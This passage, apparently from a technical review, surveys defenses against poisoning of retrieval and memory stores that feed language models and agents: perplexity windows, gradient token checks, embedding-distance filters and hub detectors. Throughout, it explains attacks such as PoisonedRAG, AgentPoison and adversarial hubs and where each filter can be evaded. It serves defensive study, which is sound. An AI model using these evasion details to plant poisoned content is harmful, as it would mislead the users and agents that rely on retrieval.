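To counter dilution, a filter can score parts of the text separately. A sliding-window filter averages the surprisal of, say, the first 20 tokens, then moves forward one token at a time and recalculates the average until the end of the text. The text's score is the highest window average. If the 50 optimized tokens in the example are contiguous, some windows contain only those tokens and average about 8 nats, however much ordinary text surrounds them. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a related method that evaluates each token individually, using its probability and context.

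A windowed filter needs its own threshold, because the maximum of many window scores is usually higher than their average. A clean 200-token passage contains ten non-overlapping 20-token windows, and if each has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the passage has about a 1% chance of being flagged. A defender should therefore calibrate on the highest-scoring window in each clean text and account for longer texts having more windows. The best window length depends on the attack. A window much longer than the optimized string includes ordinary text that partly masks the string's high perplexity, while a very short window can exceed the threshold because of a single unusual name.

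*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test of this method on emails that an assistant retrieves. The attacks were generated with beam search and contained unreadable optimized tokens. Windows of 20 tokens gave the best balance of errors, catching 81% of the attacks with no false positives and 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The filter did poorly against attacks in readable language. In another test, on Gemini 2.0, beam search attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time despite a perplexity filter, even though the attacker had not adapted them to it. One published example of these attacks is a long, readable instruction followed by about 20 random words and numbers. If the filter scored whole emails, dilution could explain the failure.

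Windows have no advantage over scoring the whole passage when an attacker spreads the optimized tokens evenly. With 5 such tokens in every 20, each window in the example averages 4.25 nats, the same as the whole passage. In practice, spreading the tokens can raise perplexity, because each one can also make the next words harder to predict. This may be why the documents with spread-out tokens in Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests always had higher perplexity than the ones with the tokens together.

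Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard retrieves three times as many texts as the language model will receive, so that clean texts can replace any it rejects. It splits each text into two halves, instead of many windows, and computes the average surprisal of each half. Cheng and colleagues call this average perplexity, although they leave out the exponential. RAGuard rejects a text if the difference between the halves is unusually large in either direction, or if the higher of the two averages is unusually high. A third test rejects texts whose embeddings are too similar to the query. Each limit is set to cut off the most extreme 2.5% of scores in a random sample of 1,000 texts from the corpus. The difference test has both an upper and a lower limit, so it rejects about 5% of the sample by itself.

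If the 50 optimized tokens are all in the first half of the example passage, that half averages 5.5 nats and the second half 3. The maximum and the difference between the halves then stand out more than the overall average of 4.25. But if the optimized tokens lie across the midpoint, 25 on each side, both halves average 4.25 and splitting the text does not help detect them, a weakness that sliding windows do not have.

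The following table shows how RAGuard and two reduced versions performed against Zou and colleagues' attack. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Tests used | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of halves only | 10.7%, 4.3% | 35.0%, 2.5% | 29.5%, 4.6% |
| Whole-text perplexity and similarity | 19.0%, 13.3% | 42.4%, 13.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |
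| RAGuard, all tests | 3.8%, 2.8% | 7.6%, 3.9% | 5.9%, 9.9% |

Splitting the text appears to help, but in Cheng and colleagues' tests, comparing the halves without the similarity test still missed about a third of the poisoned texts on two of the three datasets. The published false-positive rates are weak evidence because they are hard to reconcile. RAGuard rejects any text that fails at least one test, so removing a test cannot increase the number of rejections. Yet a version without the test for the higher half rejected 40.0% of clean texts on Natural Questions, compared with 2.8% for the full filter.

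### Checking the words that drive retrieval

GMTP, short for gradient-based masked token probability, avoids dilution by looking only at the tokens that matter most for retrieval. Kim and colleagues turned the attacker's own tool into a defense. HotFlip uses the gradient of the similarity score to choose which tokens to insert, and GMTP uses a gradient to find them again. For a query $q$ and a retrieved document $d$, it computes for each token $t$

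$$g_t = \left\|\nabla_{e_t}\,\mathrm{Sim}(E_Q(q), E_D(d))\right\|_2,$$

where $e_t$ is the token's learned vector and $E_Q$ and $E_D$ are the retriever's query and document encoders. A large value means that small changes to the token's vector would change the similarity a lot. GMTP keeps up to ten tokens with the highest values, provided that they are above the document's average.

GMTP then masks these tokens and uses BERT, a small language model trained to fill in blanks, to estimate how probable the original tokens were. Unlike GPT-2, BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap. GMTP averages the five lowest probabilities to score the document, and rejects it if the score falls below a threshold. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at a tenth of the average score for 1,000 documents known to be relevant to their queries. For the DPR retriever on Natural Questions, that average was 0.225,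 so the threshold was about 0.02. Documents poisoned with Zou and colleagues' attack averaged 0.0002.

The threshold does not need to be precise against such attacks. When Kim and colleagues calibrated it on random documents instead of relevant ones, the average for DPR on Natural Questions dropped to 0.075, but GMTP still removed at least 98% of the poisoned documents in every test. But the score depends on the query, so an operator has to compute it at query time instead of storing it with the document.

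Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO with three attacks:

- **PoisonedRAG**, the attack by Zou and colleagues, with five documents for each of 200 questions.
- **Phantom**, which uses HotFlip to make documents appear for queries that contain a trigger word, here "iPhone".
- **AdvDecoding**, which uses the same trigger but has a language model suggest tokens and favors natural wording.

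GMTP removed 95.7% to 100% of the poisoned documents in the top ten, depending on the attack, dataset and retriever. Its false-positive rate was 3.9% to 5.1% without an attack and 2.3% to 4.3% during one. The whole-text perplexity filter did about as well against PoisonedRAG and Phantom, but it removed only 2% to 87% of AdvDecoding's documents, whose wording the attacker had kept more fluent. The results for Phantom and AdvDecoding are much weaker evidence than those for PoisonedRAG, because they come from only five poisoned documents per trigger, which the retriever returned for many queries, while PoisonedRAG used 1,000 documents.

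The false positives also harmed search quality more than their rate suggests. Kim and colleagues measured search quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. With Contriever and no attack, GMTP lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.33 on MS MARCO and from 0.59 to 0.50 on HotpotQA, while the perplexity filter changed it very little. A filter that rejects about one clean document in twenty can lower the score this much only if many of the rejected documents are relevant. That is plausible, because the words that connect a document to a question are often rare names or technical terms, which BERT also predicts poorly.

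GMTP relies on finding optimized tokens. When Kim and colleagues reduced PoisonedRAG's optimized tokens from 30 to five, the filter still removed at least 96% of the poisoned documents. With a single optimized token, it removed 50% on Natural Questions, 57% on MS MARCO and 70% on HotpotQA. The retriever returned fewer poisoned documents in that case, but their false statements were often similar enough to the questions to be retrieved with little optimization. Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on documents written entirely in natural language and expect that it may struggle with them.

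### Removing the words instead of the document

RAGMask, which Pathmanathan and colleagues published in December 2025, also looks for the words that cause a document to be retrieved, but does not check whether they are probable. It retrieves more documents than it needs and divides each into short segments. It masks one segment at a time and measures how far the document's similarity to the query falls. If the drop reaches a set threshold, RAGMask leaves that segment out. It then reranks the documents by how similar their remaining text is to the query and passes on the highest-ranked ones. A poisoned document whose similarity came from a few inserted tokens should fall in the ranking, whether those tokens were gibberish or a fluent copy of the question.

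This can take a lot of computation. Ten documents of 200 tokens each, masked ten tokens at a time, require 200 extra runs of the retriever for every query. Setting the limit also involves a trade-off, because a clean document may owe much of its similarity to a single sentence that answers the question. If the limit is too low, RAGMask will remove that sentence and lower the document's rank.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGMask with four retrievers on Natural Questions and FiQA. The attacks were the two forms of HotFlip, documents with the query added to them, and documents paraphrased by a language model trained to make the retriever return them. RAGMask reduced retrieval of all four kinds of poison with only a small loss of relevant documents. The perplexity filter could not distinguish the last two kinds from clean text, since their perplexities of 53 to 119 were below the 143 for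 clean documents. But according to Pathmanathan and colleagues, RAGMask cannot recognize a short false answer such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The words that make this answer similar to a question about the French capital would also make a true answer relevant.

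## Filters based on vector length and position in embedding space

A filter can also examine only a text's embedding. This adds little computation because the retriever has to compute the embedding anyway. Some of these filters flag unusually long vectors, and others flag those that lie away from the vectors of clean texts.

### Capping vector length

Under the dot product, a long vector can outrank a better match. For a query of length one, a passage with norm 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 scores 1.0, while a passage with norm 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 scores only 0.8. Norm clipping removes most of this advantage. It shortens every passage vector that is longer than a limit $\alpha$, without changing its direction:

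$$E_{\text{clip}}(p) = E_p(p)\,\frac{\min(\|E_p(p)\|,\ \alpha)}{\|E_p(p)\|}.$$

With a limit of 1, the long passage's score falls to 0.5 and the better match ranks first.

Zhong and colleagues, who proposed this defense against their own attack, printed the fraction upside down. Taken literally, their formula would lengthen the vectors it is meant to shorten. With a limit of 1.75, a vector of norm 8.5 would grow to about 41. This is probably just a misprint, since clipping worked well in their experiment with Contriever on Natural Questions:

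| Limit on the norm | Attack success (retrieval in the top 20) | Top-20 accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Close to 0 | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Clipping vector lengths to a limit close to zero makes them all the same, so the ranking is the same as under cosine similarity. A limit of 1.75 nearly stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Even the loosest limit, which affects only passages with norms above 2.25, lowered accuracy by more than four points, so Contriever's vector lengths seem to carry some information about which passages are useful. Clipping rejects no passages, so it has no false-positive rate, but it makes search results worse.

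The low success rates are for passages that Zhong and colleagues optimized without a limit on vector length. An attacker who knows about the limit can optimize the clipped score instead, so that the search improves the passage's direction once extra length stops helping. The table does not show how well such passages would do, but attacks on retrievers that use cosine similarity give some idea, because those retrievers ignore vector length. They still returned passages made with GASLITE, the stronger attack by Ben-Tov and Sharif, for many unseen queries about a chosen subject.

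Zhong and colleagues warned that vector length may be less useful for detection when an attacker targets a narrower set of queries or when a retriever has a more complex design, such as ColBERT. ColBERT stores a separate vector for each token of a passage and adds up the best matches, so a passage has no single vector length to cap. It was harder to attack than Contriever, but 50 poisoned passages of 250 tokens each still reached the top 20 for 20.1% of Natural Questions queries.

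A defender can also reject long vectors instead of shortening them. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, using medical collections and three retrievers. The filter was effective only with Contriever. They suggest this is because Contriever gives longer documents longer vectors, whereas MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical text, does not. Each of their poisoned documents was a question followed by extra text. If the filter mostly responded to document length, it would also tend to reject long legitimate documents.

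### When every vector has length one

A filter on vector length (the norm) cannot separate poisoned entries from clean ones in systems that scale every embedding to length one. Kumar and Sahaym note that the norm test therefore had no effect in one of their baselines, which combines it with a search for duplicates.

A system that scales its vectors to the same length ranks entries by direction alone, so an attacker who optimizes for that system gains nothing from extra length. An operator who records each vector's length before scaling might still detect poison made for a different system that uses the dot product.

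Scaling preserves the direction of a vector, so a defender can still examine where the entry lies. For two unit vectors, distance and cosine similarity carry the same information:

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b).$$

Two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 0.63 apart, and two unrelated texts with a similarity of 0 are about 1.41 apart.

### Distance from the average clean text

The simplest position filter averages the embeddings of trusted texts and rejects any entry that lies too far from the average. Ordinary distance works poorly here, because clean embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this:

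$$D(t) = \sqrt{(t-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (t-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the trusted embeddings and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. The formula is easier to read along the matrix's eigenvectors $u_i$, a set of perpendicular directions in which the coordinates vary independently of each other in the linear sense. If the variance along $u_i$ is $\lambda_i$, then

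$$D(t)^2 = \sum_i \frac{\left(u_i\cdot(t-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The distance therefore counts standard deviations instead of raw units. Suppose clean texts have a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second. An entry at (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean but only 1.5 standard deviations away. An entry at (0, 1) is only 1 unit from the mean but 5 standard deviations away, so it is more suspicious. *LatentAudit* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance for the same reason when checking whether a model's answer stays close to the documents it retrieved.

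To use this distance, a defender has to estimate the covariance matrix, which is hard when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. For Contriever's 768 dimensions, the matrix has 295,296 separate entries. If there are fewer trusted texts than dimensions, their embeddings do not vary in some directions, and the formula would divide by zero.

Xian and colleagues deal with this through shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix $S$ with one that has equal variance in all directions:

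$$\Sigma_\beta = (1-\beta)S + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I.$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance per dimension, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that they choose by cross-validation. Shrinkage makes the estimate stable but less sensitive to small shifts. In the two-dimensional example, $\beta = 0.1$ raises the standard deviation along the second axis from 0.2 to 0.49, which puts the entry at (0, 1) about two standard deviations from the mean.

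### Medical documents with a question attached

Xian and colleagues designed their filter for an attack that needs no optimization. The attacker takes a question that users are likely to ask and adds any text they want the system to retrieve, such as a false treatment recommendation or someone's personal data. Xian and colleagues tested 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, question set and added text. The poisoned document ranked first or second for 58% to 100% of questions, depending on the combination. When GPT-4 reworded the users' questions so that they no longer exactly matched those in the poisoned documents, the success rate was still about 80% in most cases.

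They explain this by how the embedding moves when the attacker adds text. Write $f(q)$ for the embedding of the question. If the added text is nearly unrelated to the question, the embedding of the combined document is roughly $f(q) + v$, where $v$ is perpendicular to $f(q)$. The dot product with the question is then

$$f(q)\cdot(f(q)+v) = \|f(q)\|^2 + f(q)\cdot v \approx \|f(q)\|^2.$$

With Contriever, the dot product of a question's embedding with itself averaged 2.95, and adding text changed this by only 0.05 to 0.13 on average.

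Cosine similarity does fall, because the combined vector is longer. If $v$ is as long as $f(q)$, the similarity is 0.71, an angle of 45°. With Contriever, the five closest clean documents in a collection of medical textbooks were much further from the question, at an average angle of about 70°, a similarity of about 0.34. With MedCPT, the average angle was between 41° and 53°, depending on the question set. A document that contains the question can therefore be a much closer match than any document that answers it.

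This gap also helps a defender, because poison that lies near the questions should be far from the clean documents. Xian and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis filter with shrinkage to clean documents associated with the questions they wanted to protect, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those documents' scores. They describe detection as near-perfect in almost all cases across their three medical collections. The filter also removed more than 95% of poisoned texts made with the attack by Zou and colleagues.

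The threshold is chosen to reject 5% of the clean documents used to set it. It may reject a higher share of new clean documents, because the mean and covariance were estimated from the original documents and fit them better. The filter also covers only questions that the defender has chosen to protect and for which clean documents are available.

The experiment also made detection easier because only one of the five kinds of added text, a set of synthetic diagnoses, was clearly medical. The others were synthetic personal data and passages written to answer general questions. A document that joins a medical question to a passage about something else is unusual in a medical collection because of both the question and the passage's subject. The results are therefore good evidence that the filter can recognize foreign material in a specialized corpus, but weaker evidence that it would recognize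 a false medical statement written in the style of a textbook.

### Directions in which clean texts barely vary

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, which can hide a large deviation in just one. If clean embeddings follow a normal distribution in 384 dimensions, each direction contributes 1 to the squared distance on average, so the squared distance for clean texts averages 384, with a standard deviation of about 28. If a poisoned entry is typical except for a shift of five standard deviations in one direction, the shift adds about 25 to its squared distance, which is less than the ordinary variation among clean texts.

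The directional relative shifts (DRS) filter computes the eigenvectors of the clean covariance matrix, keeps only those along which clean texts vary little, and measures how far an entry has moved along them. If it kept 20 directions in this example, clean texts would score 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. The same shift of 25 would then raise the score by four standard deviations if it was in one of those 20 directions. Poisoned text that shifts only in other directions would not trigger the filter.

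In a specialized corpus, poisoned passages may well differ from clean ones along directions in which the clean embeddings vary little. Textbook passages, for example, rarely begin with a question. If some direction in the embedding space mainly separates questions from statements, the clean passages will hardly vary along it, and a poisoned passage that begins with the target question will stand out. Entries in a memory that stores users' own questions would vary more along that direction, so the same passage would be less unusual there.

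Little published evidence shows how well DRS works outside its original tests. According to Kumar and Sahaym, its developers tested it on medical questions, using the attack by Zou and colleagues, and on attacks against AI agents, but released no code. The developers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the clean data used to fit the filter, and reported only the 1% false-positive rate that this implies. A direction with low variance in one sample can have more in the next, partly by chance, so new clean texts will often score higher than those used for fitting. Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold on clean texts held out from fitting, but their version still rejected far more than 1% of clean texts.

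### Why diverse memories are harder

Mahalanobis distance treats clean texts as one cloud around a center. That may be a reasonable approximation for a collection of medical abstracts, but an assistant's memory is more varied. The synthetic memory Gowda built for experiments contained 1,000 notes of seven kinds: task reminders, calendar events, user preferences, facts, document references, configuration settings and conversation records.

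Suppose a memory contains only two kinds of notes, half embedded near (−5, 0) and half near (5, 0). Their mean is (0, 0), where there are no notes. The standard deviation along the first axis is about 5, so each clean note is about one standard deviation from the mean. A poisoned note at (0, 0) is at distance zero, so a filter that measures distance from a single center would rank it as more normal than any clean note.

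Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem. It measures how far a new entry is from the closest trusted entries, such as the ten closest, and makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. In the example, the note at (0, 0) is about 5 units from its nearest neighbor, while a clean note has neighbors close by. But the method needs enough trusted notes of each kind, because the first note of a new kind will look isolated.

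The neighbors also have to be trusted. If the filter compares entries with everything in the store, an attacker can insert several similar entries that serve as one another's neighbors. Zou and colleagues inserted five texts per question, so each text would have four close neighbors.

Gowda compared both methods on the synthetic memory, using unit-length, 384-dimensional MiniLM embeddings. The attacks were AgentPoison, which uses a secret trigger phrase, and MINJA and InjecMEM, which need no trigger. In MINJA, the attacker can only send queries to the assistant and relies on it to save the poison. InjecMEM limits the attacker to a single interaction with the assistant.

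| Attack | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: poison caught | Nearest neighbors: AUROC | Nearest neighbors: poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0.42 | 100% | 0.53 | 0% |
| MINJA | 0.69 | 100% | 0.79 | 40% |
| InjecMEM | 0.45 | 100% | 0.53 | 0% |

At its threshold, the Mahalanobis filter caught every poisoned note but also flagged 96.4% of clean ones, which makes it useless. Gowda argues that memory notes are too diverse for the filter to distinguish poisoned notes from unusual but harmless ones.

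Diversity could explain the low AUROC values, but it probably does not fully explain the false-positive rate. Gowda seems to have set the threshold two standard deviations above the calibration notes' mean score, and in any distribution, at most 20% of values can be that far above the mean. If the calibration notes had been as diverse as the rest, their scores would also have varied widely, which would have raised the threshold. Since 96.4% of new clean notes exceeded it, they must have scored systematically higher than the calibration notes.

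A small calibration set could have caused these false positives. Gowda calibrated the study's own filter on 50 clean notes. If the Mahalanobis filter used the same notes, at least 335 of the 384 dimensions would have no measured variance, because 50 notes can vary in at most 49 directions around their mean. Without strong shrinkage, almost any new note would appear extremely unusual. More calibration notes or more shrinkage might reduce the false positives considerably.

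However, a better threshold would not fix the ranking, which was about as good as chance for AgentPoison and InjecMEM with both methods. The catch rates for nearest neighbors are multiples of 20%, which suggests that there were only five poisoned notes per attack. With so few, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.13, so 0.42 and 0.45 do not show that poisoned notes looked more normal than clean ones. They could plausibly look more normal, because Gowda's version of AgentPoison starts from a passage near the center of the target queries, and InjecMEM uses broad wording meant to match many topics. Both kinds of text may lie near the center of the embeddings. The results for MINJA are better, but nearest-neighbor distance still caught only 40% of its notes at the threshold.

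### Useful entries lie near queries too

Position filters flag entries that are far from clean texts, but an attacker needs entries that are close to users' queries. An entry close to the queries must be far from clean texts only if the clean texts are themselves far from the queries. For vectors of equal length, a poisoned entry only has to be at a smaller angle to the query than the k-th closest clean entry to reach the top-k.

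With Contriever, the five closest documents in the medical textbook collection averaged about 70° from the question. A poisoned document of the same vector length at 65° would usually reach the top five, yet be about as far from the question as a good clean match. The poisoned documents that Xian and colleagues detected were probably much closer than necessary, because they contained the whole question. An attacker can leave out the question and still have some success, since the false statements that Zou and colleagues inserted without it often reached the top five.

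Moving the threshold doesn't solve this problem, because a filter strict enough to reject everything near a question would also reject the passages that answer it. In a memory, the note about a user's allergy has to lie close to later questions about what the user can eat, and so does a false note saying the user has no allergies. The two notes share a subject and most of their words, so a retriever is likely to place them close together.

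An attack with a secret trigger is a partial exception, since AgentPoison's original design moves triggered queries and the poison into a region of the embedding space away from clean entries. Such an attack could be easier for a position filter to detect, although neither method in Gowda's comparison detected it reliably.

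## Filters based on how often an entry is retrieved

An entry whose embedding lies in the middle of the clean texts will pass a distance filter, but it may be retrieved for far more queries than its subject explains. To find such entries, a defender can run many queries and record each entry's retrieval rate, the share of queries for which it appears in the top-k. Each query retrieves k entries, so the average rate in a store of N entries is always k/N. The calculation does not use the entry's wording, so a fluent passage retrieved for thousands of unrelated questions is as easy to detect as gibberish retrieved as often.

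### Natural hubs

Hubs also arise without an attacker, because in high-dimensional spaces an entry near the mean of the data is a close neighbor of many other points. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) calls this effect spatial centrality. Suppose the coordinates of all embeddings vary independently with a variance of 1. In two dimensions, the squared distance between two random points averages 4, with a standard deviation of 4, while the squared distance from a point to the mean averages 2, so many random points are closer to a given point than the mean is. In 100 dimensions, the two averages are 200 and 100, but the standard deviation is only about 28, so a random point is closer than the mean only if its squared distance is more than about 3.5 standard deviations below average.

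The effect weakens as a store grows, because a larger store is more likely to contain an entry unusually close to any given query. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, observed this with real embeddings in stores of 100 to 100,000 documents. They also found that hardly any documents lie near the mean, which is the best position for a hub, so an attacker can place an entry there.

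Scaling vectors to length one removes most natural hubs from idealized data. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) measures the skewness of retrieval counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. For normally distributed points, skewness rose from −0.10 to 11.62 as the number of dimensions increased, but only to 0.37 when the vectors had length one. Real embeddings are closer together than such data, and Li, Zhou and colleagues found that central points still had many neighbors under cosine similarity.

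### Hubs made on purpose

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can make an entry rank first for far more queries than natural hubs do. They used a collection of 5,000 photographs that users search by typing captions. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then made small changes to the pixels of an ordinary photograph to move its embedding toward that average. The altered photograph ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 test captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102, and an average photograph would rank first for five.

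The attack worked so well partly because the model, ImageBind, places images and captions in separate regions of the embedding space. A caption's similarity to its correct photograph averaged only 0.311, while the altered photograph averaged 0.392 across all captions, so it was usually the closer match. Hubs were much weaker when both the queries and the stored items were images. With one model, they ranked first for only 4.1% of queries, although they reached the top ten of 200 images for 90.7%. An attacker who writes text also has to choose discrete tokens instead of adjusting pixels slightly. The result on the 21,000 captions is therefore weak evidence of what one passage could achieve in a text corpus, although the early token-level attacks on Contriever also produced very strong hubs.

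### How the Adversarial Hubness Detector scores an entry

The Adversarial Hubness Detector, an open-source tool that Habler and colleagues built at Cisco, scans an existing store for hubs. It first assembles a set of queries. The published tests used 10,000, half of them embeddings of random stored items and half the centers of clusters of items. The tool can also include real user queries.

The tool then retrieves the top 20 items for each query and counts how often each item appears. An appearance counts for more if the item ranks near the top or lies very close to the query.

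Next, it converts each rate into a robust z-score, which measures how far the rate lies from the median. If $r_i$ is the rate of item $i$ and $m$ is the median rate, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of $|r_i - m|$, and the usual form of the score is

$$z_i = 0.6745\,\frac{r_i - m}{\mathrm{MAD}}.$$

In normally distributed data, the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, so multiplying by 0.6745 puts the score on the same scale as an ordinary z-score. If the median rate is 0.3% and the MAD is 0.1%, an entry with a rate of 2% scores 0.6745 × 17, or about 11.5. Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats.

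An ordinary z-score uses the mean and standard deviation, which strong hubs can distort enough to hide weaker hubs. Suppose a store of 1,000 entries contains ten hubs with rates of 20%, while almost all other entries have rates near 0.3%. The hubs raise the mean to about 0.5% and the standard deviation to about 2%. The entry with a rate of 2% would score only about 0.8. The median and MAD barely change, so the entry's robust score stays near 11.5.

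The robust score can be undefined in very large stores. With 10,000 queries and 20 results each, at most 200,000 items can appear. In a store of a million, at least 80% of items therefore have a count of zero, so the median and the MAD are both zero and the formula divides by zero. Habler and colleagues describe no remedy, although their largest test was of this size. Pathak and Sharma avoid the problem in a similar score by setting a minimum for the denominator. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler filter that took the median over only the items that appeared at least once and removed any item with a count more than twice that median.

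Another part of the tool measures whether an item's appearances come from many subjects or just one. It sorts the queries into $C$ clusters and computes the share $p_c$ of the item's appearances that comes from each cluster. The spread score is the normalized entropy

$$s = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c.$$

With four clusters, an item scores 1 if it appears equally often in all of them and 0 if it appears in only one. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a score of 0.68. In the published tests, hubs meant for all kinds of queries scored 0.92 and those meant for one subject scored 0.06.

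Finally, the tool adds a little random noise to the queries and checks whether the 200 most suspicious items still appear as often. It treats stability as a sign of a hub, because a central item should remain close to a query that has moved slightly. Habler and colleagues credit this test with catching "brittle" hubs that they made by averaging document embeddings, whose counts changed by up to 68% under noise. But by the tool's own rule, such instability should make an item less suspicious. The noise in that experiment was also large, with a standard deviation of 0.15 per coordinate. In 512 dimensions, the noise vector would be more than three times as long as a query of length one.

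The total score is a weighted sum of the robust z-score (weight 1), spread (0.3), stability (0.2) and two further scores (0.5 each). These two are used to detect hubs confined to one subject and items retrieved mostly for queries of another type, such as images for text queries. By default the tool labels the top 1% as high risk, so it will report high-risk items even in a store with no poisoned entries.

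### Results with planted hubs

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in two image collections and in FiQA, a collection of financial text, each cut to about 5,000 items. In each image collection, nine of the ten hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items (0.2% of the store), and all ten were among the top 20 (0.4%), along with ten clean items. In FiQA, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs.

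The false-positive rates are very low, about 0.02% for the shorter list and 0.2% for the longer one. But the nine-out-of-ten result comes from a small sample, and a defender would not know how many hubs to look for. The paper also states in places that reviewing 0.1% of the items found every hub. This is impossible in the image collections, where 0.1% is about five or six items and there are ten hubs. In a separate test of the tool's components, a list of that length contained 50% of the hubs. In the same test, retrieval frequency alone found 80% of hubs in the top 0.2%, and adding the spread score raised this to 100%.

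Habler and colleagues ran the tool on one million web passages from MS MARCO to see how it behaves without an attack. Of these passages, 99% scored below 2.3, 99.9% scored below 5.0, and all scored below 10. The planted hubs in the smaller collections had scored between 13 and 17, so the researchers suggest investigating anything above 10.

That limit would have flagged none of the million passages, but the audit does not show that it would have caught a hub there, because nobody planted one. The scores of 13 to 17 come from stores 200 times smaller, where the distribution of retrieval counts is too different for the scores to be directly comparable. With 10,000 queries returning 20 results each, the average item appears 40 times in a store of 5,000 items, compared with 0.2 times in a store of a million.

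Detection also weakened as the share of poison grew. Using only the robust z-score on five collections, Habler and colleagues found an AUROC of 1.0 when hubs made up at most 2% of the store. The average fell to 0.92 at 10% and 0.82 at 30%, and for a collection of program code it was 0.76 at 10%. One reason is that more hubs share the same k places, so each is retrieved less often. The hubs also shift the median and the MAD. Habler and colleagues point out that a share of 10% would be conspicuous in a large corpus. In a memory of 200 notes, however, it is only 20 notes.

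The attacks in these tests were not adapted to the detector. Habler and colleagues also optimized the hubs as vectors, without writing any text for them. The FiQA results therefore show that the tool can find such a vector, but not that an attacker could write a passage that the retriever would map to that vector.

Pathak and Sharma tested this last step by using HotFlip to turn hub vectors into strings of 32 tokens. The strings reached about 86% of the vectors' cosine similarity. Their filter, which applies the same idea to new documents, caught an average of 91% of these hubs over five runs (range 79% to 100%). But the strings were not fluent, so a perplexity filter would probably catch many of them as well. The experiment did not include the harder case of a hub written in natural prose.

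### Hubs limited to one subject

An attacker can make a hub less conspicuous by targeting only queries about one subject. Zhang and colleagues divided the captions into 1,000 clusters and made a hub for each of several clusters. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their own cluster and for 8.6% of captions overall. The researchers then tried query-bank normalization, which lowers an item's similarity score if the item closely matches many queries in a bank of typical ones. With normalization, a general hub went from ranking first for 85.1% of captions to ranking first for none, but the single-cluster hubs still ranked first for 95.3% of their targets.

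Habler and colleagues had a similar problem with their detector. They planted ten malicious hubs, each aimed at one subject, alongside 15 harmless hubs that appeared for queries of all kinds. They reviewed only the ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were harmless hubs. Yet the AUROC was 0.995, which in a store of 5,000 items means that about 25 clean items rank above each malicious one on average. The scores were therefore informative, but the review list was too short. When the researchers scanned with queries from the targeted subject only, they found all ten malicious hubs.

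Pathak and Sharma tested five embedding models and did not find the same benefit. Scoring each subject separately caught no more hubs than scoring all queries together. They suggest this is because embeddings crowd together, so moving a vector toward the queries on one subject usually moves it toward queries on other subjects too. In their main test, a hub that appeared for 59% of queries on its target subject also appeared for 6.6% of all queries, which was more than enough for the filter to detect it. When they suppressed retrieval for other subjects more strongly, the hub appeared for only 25% of queries on its target subject, and the filter still caught it 92.5% of the time.

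The two results can both be right, because the filters use their scores differently. Pathak and Sharma reject every document above a fixed threshold, so harmless hubs cannot push malicious ones off a list. Their threshold was also low, at about four of 5,571 test queries. Their finding that one overall threshold is enough had exceptions. With E5-large, the embedding model whose vectors were packed most closely together, both methods caught only 58% of the single-subject hubs. In a narrow collection of COVID-19 research, a hub could be effective on its subject and still escape both methods.

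The low threshold rejected about 1% of ordinary documents and a similar share of general overviews, but 86% of natural hubs, which Pathak and Sharma defined as the 1% of documents that appeared most often. This is expected, because a filter that rejects the most frequently retrieved 1% will mostly reject natural hubs. Users see these documents most often, so losing them may harm search much more than a false-positive rate of 1% suggests. Pathak and Sharma propose checking where such documents came from before deciding whether to keep them.

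### When the test queries differ from real ones

A scan can find only hubs that appear in the results of its test queries. Li, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with their count filter, which used the embeddings of stored documents as test queries. They placed poisoned vectors at the centers of clusters of stored documents in one attack, and at the centers of clusters of questions from public datasets in the other. The poisoned vectors made up 1% of the store. The table shows their share of top-ten places before and after filtering.

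| Dataset | Placed among documents: before | After | Placed among questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 7.1% | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% | 1.5% | 39.0% | 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% | 1.6% | 81.5% | 68.1% |

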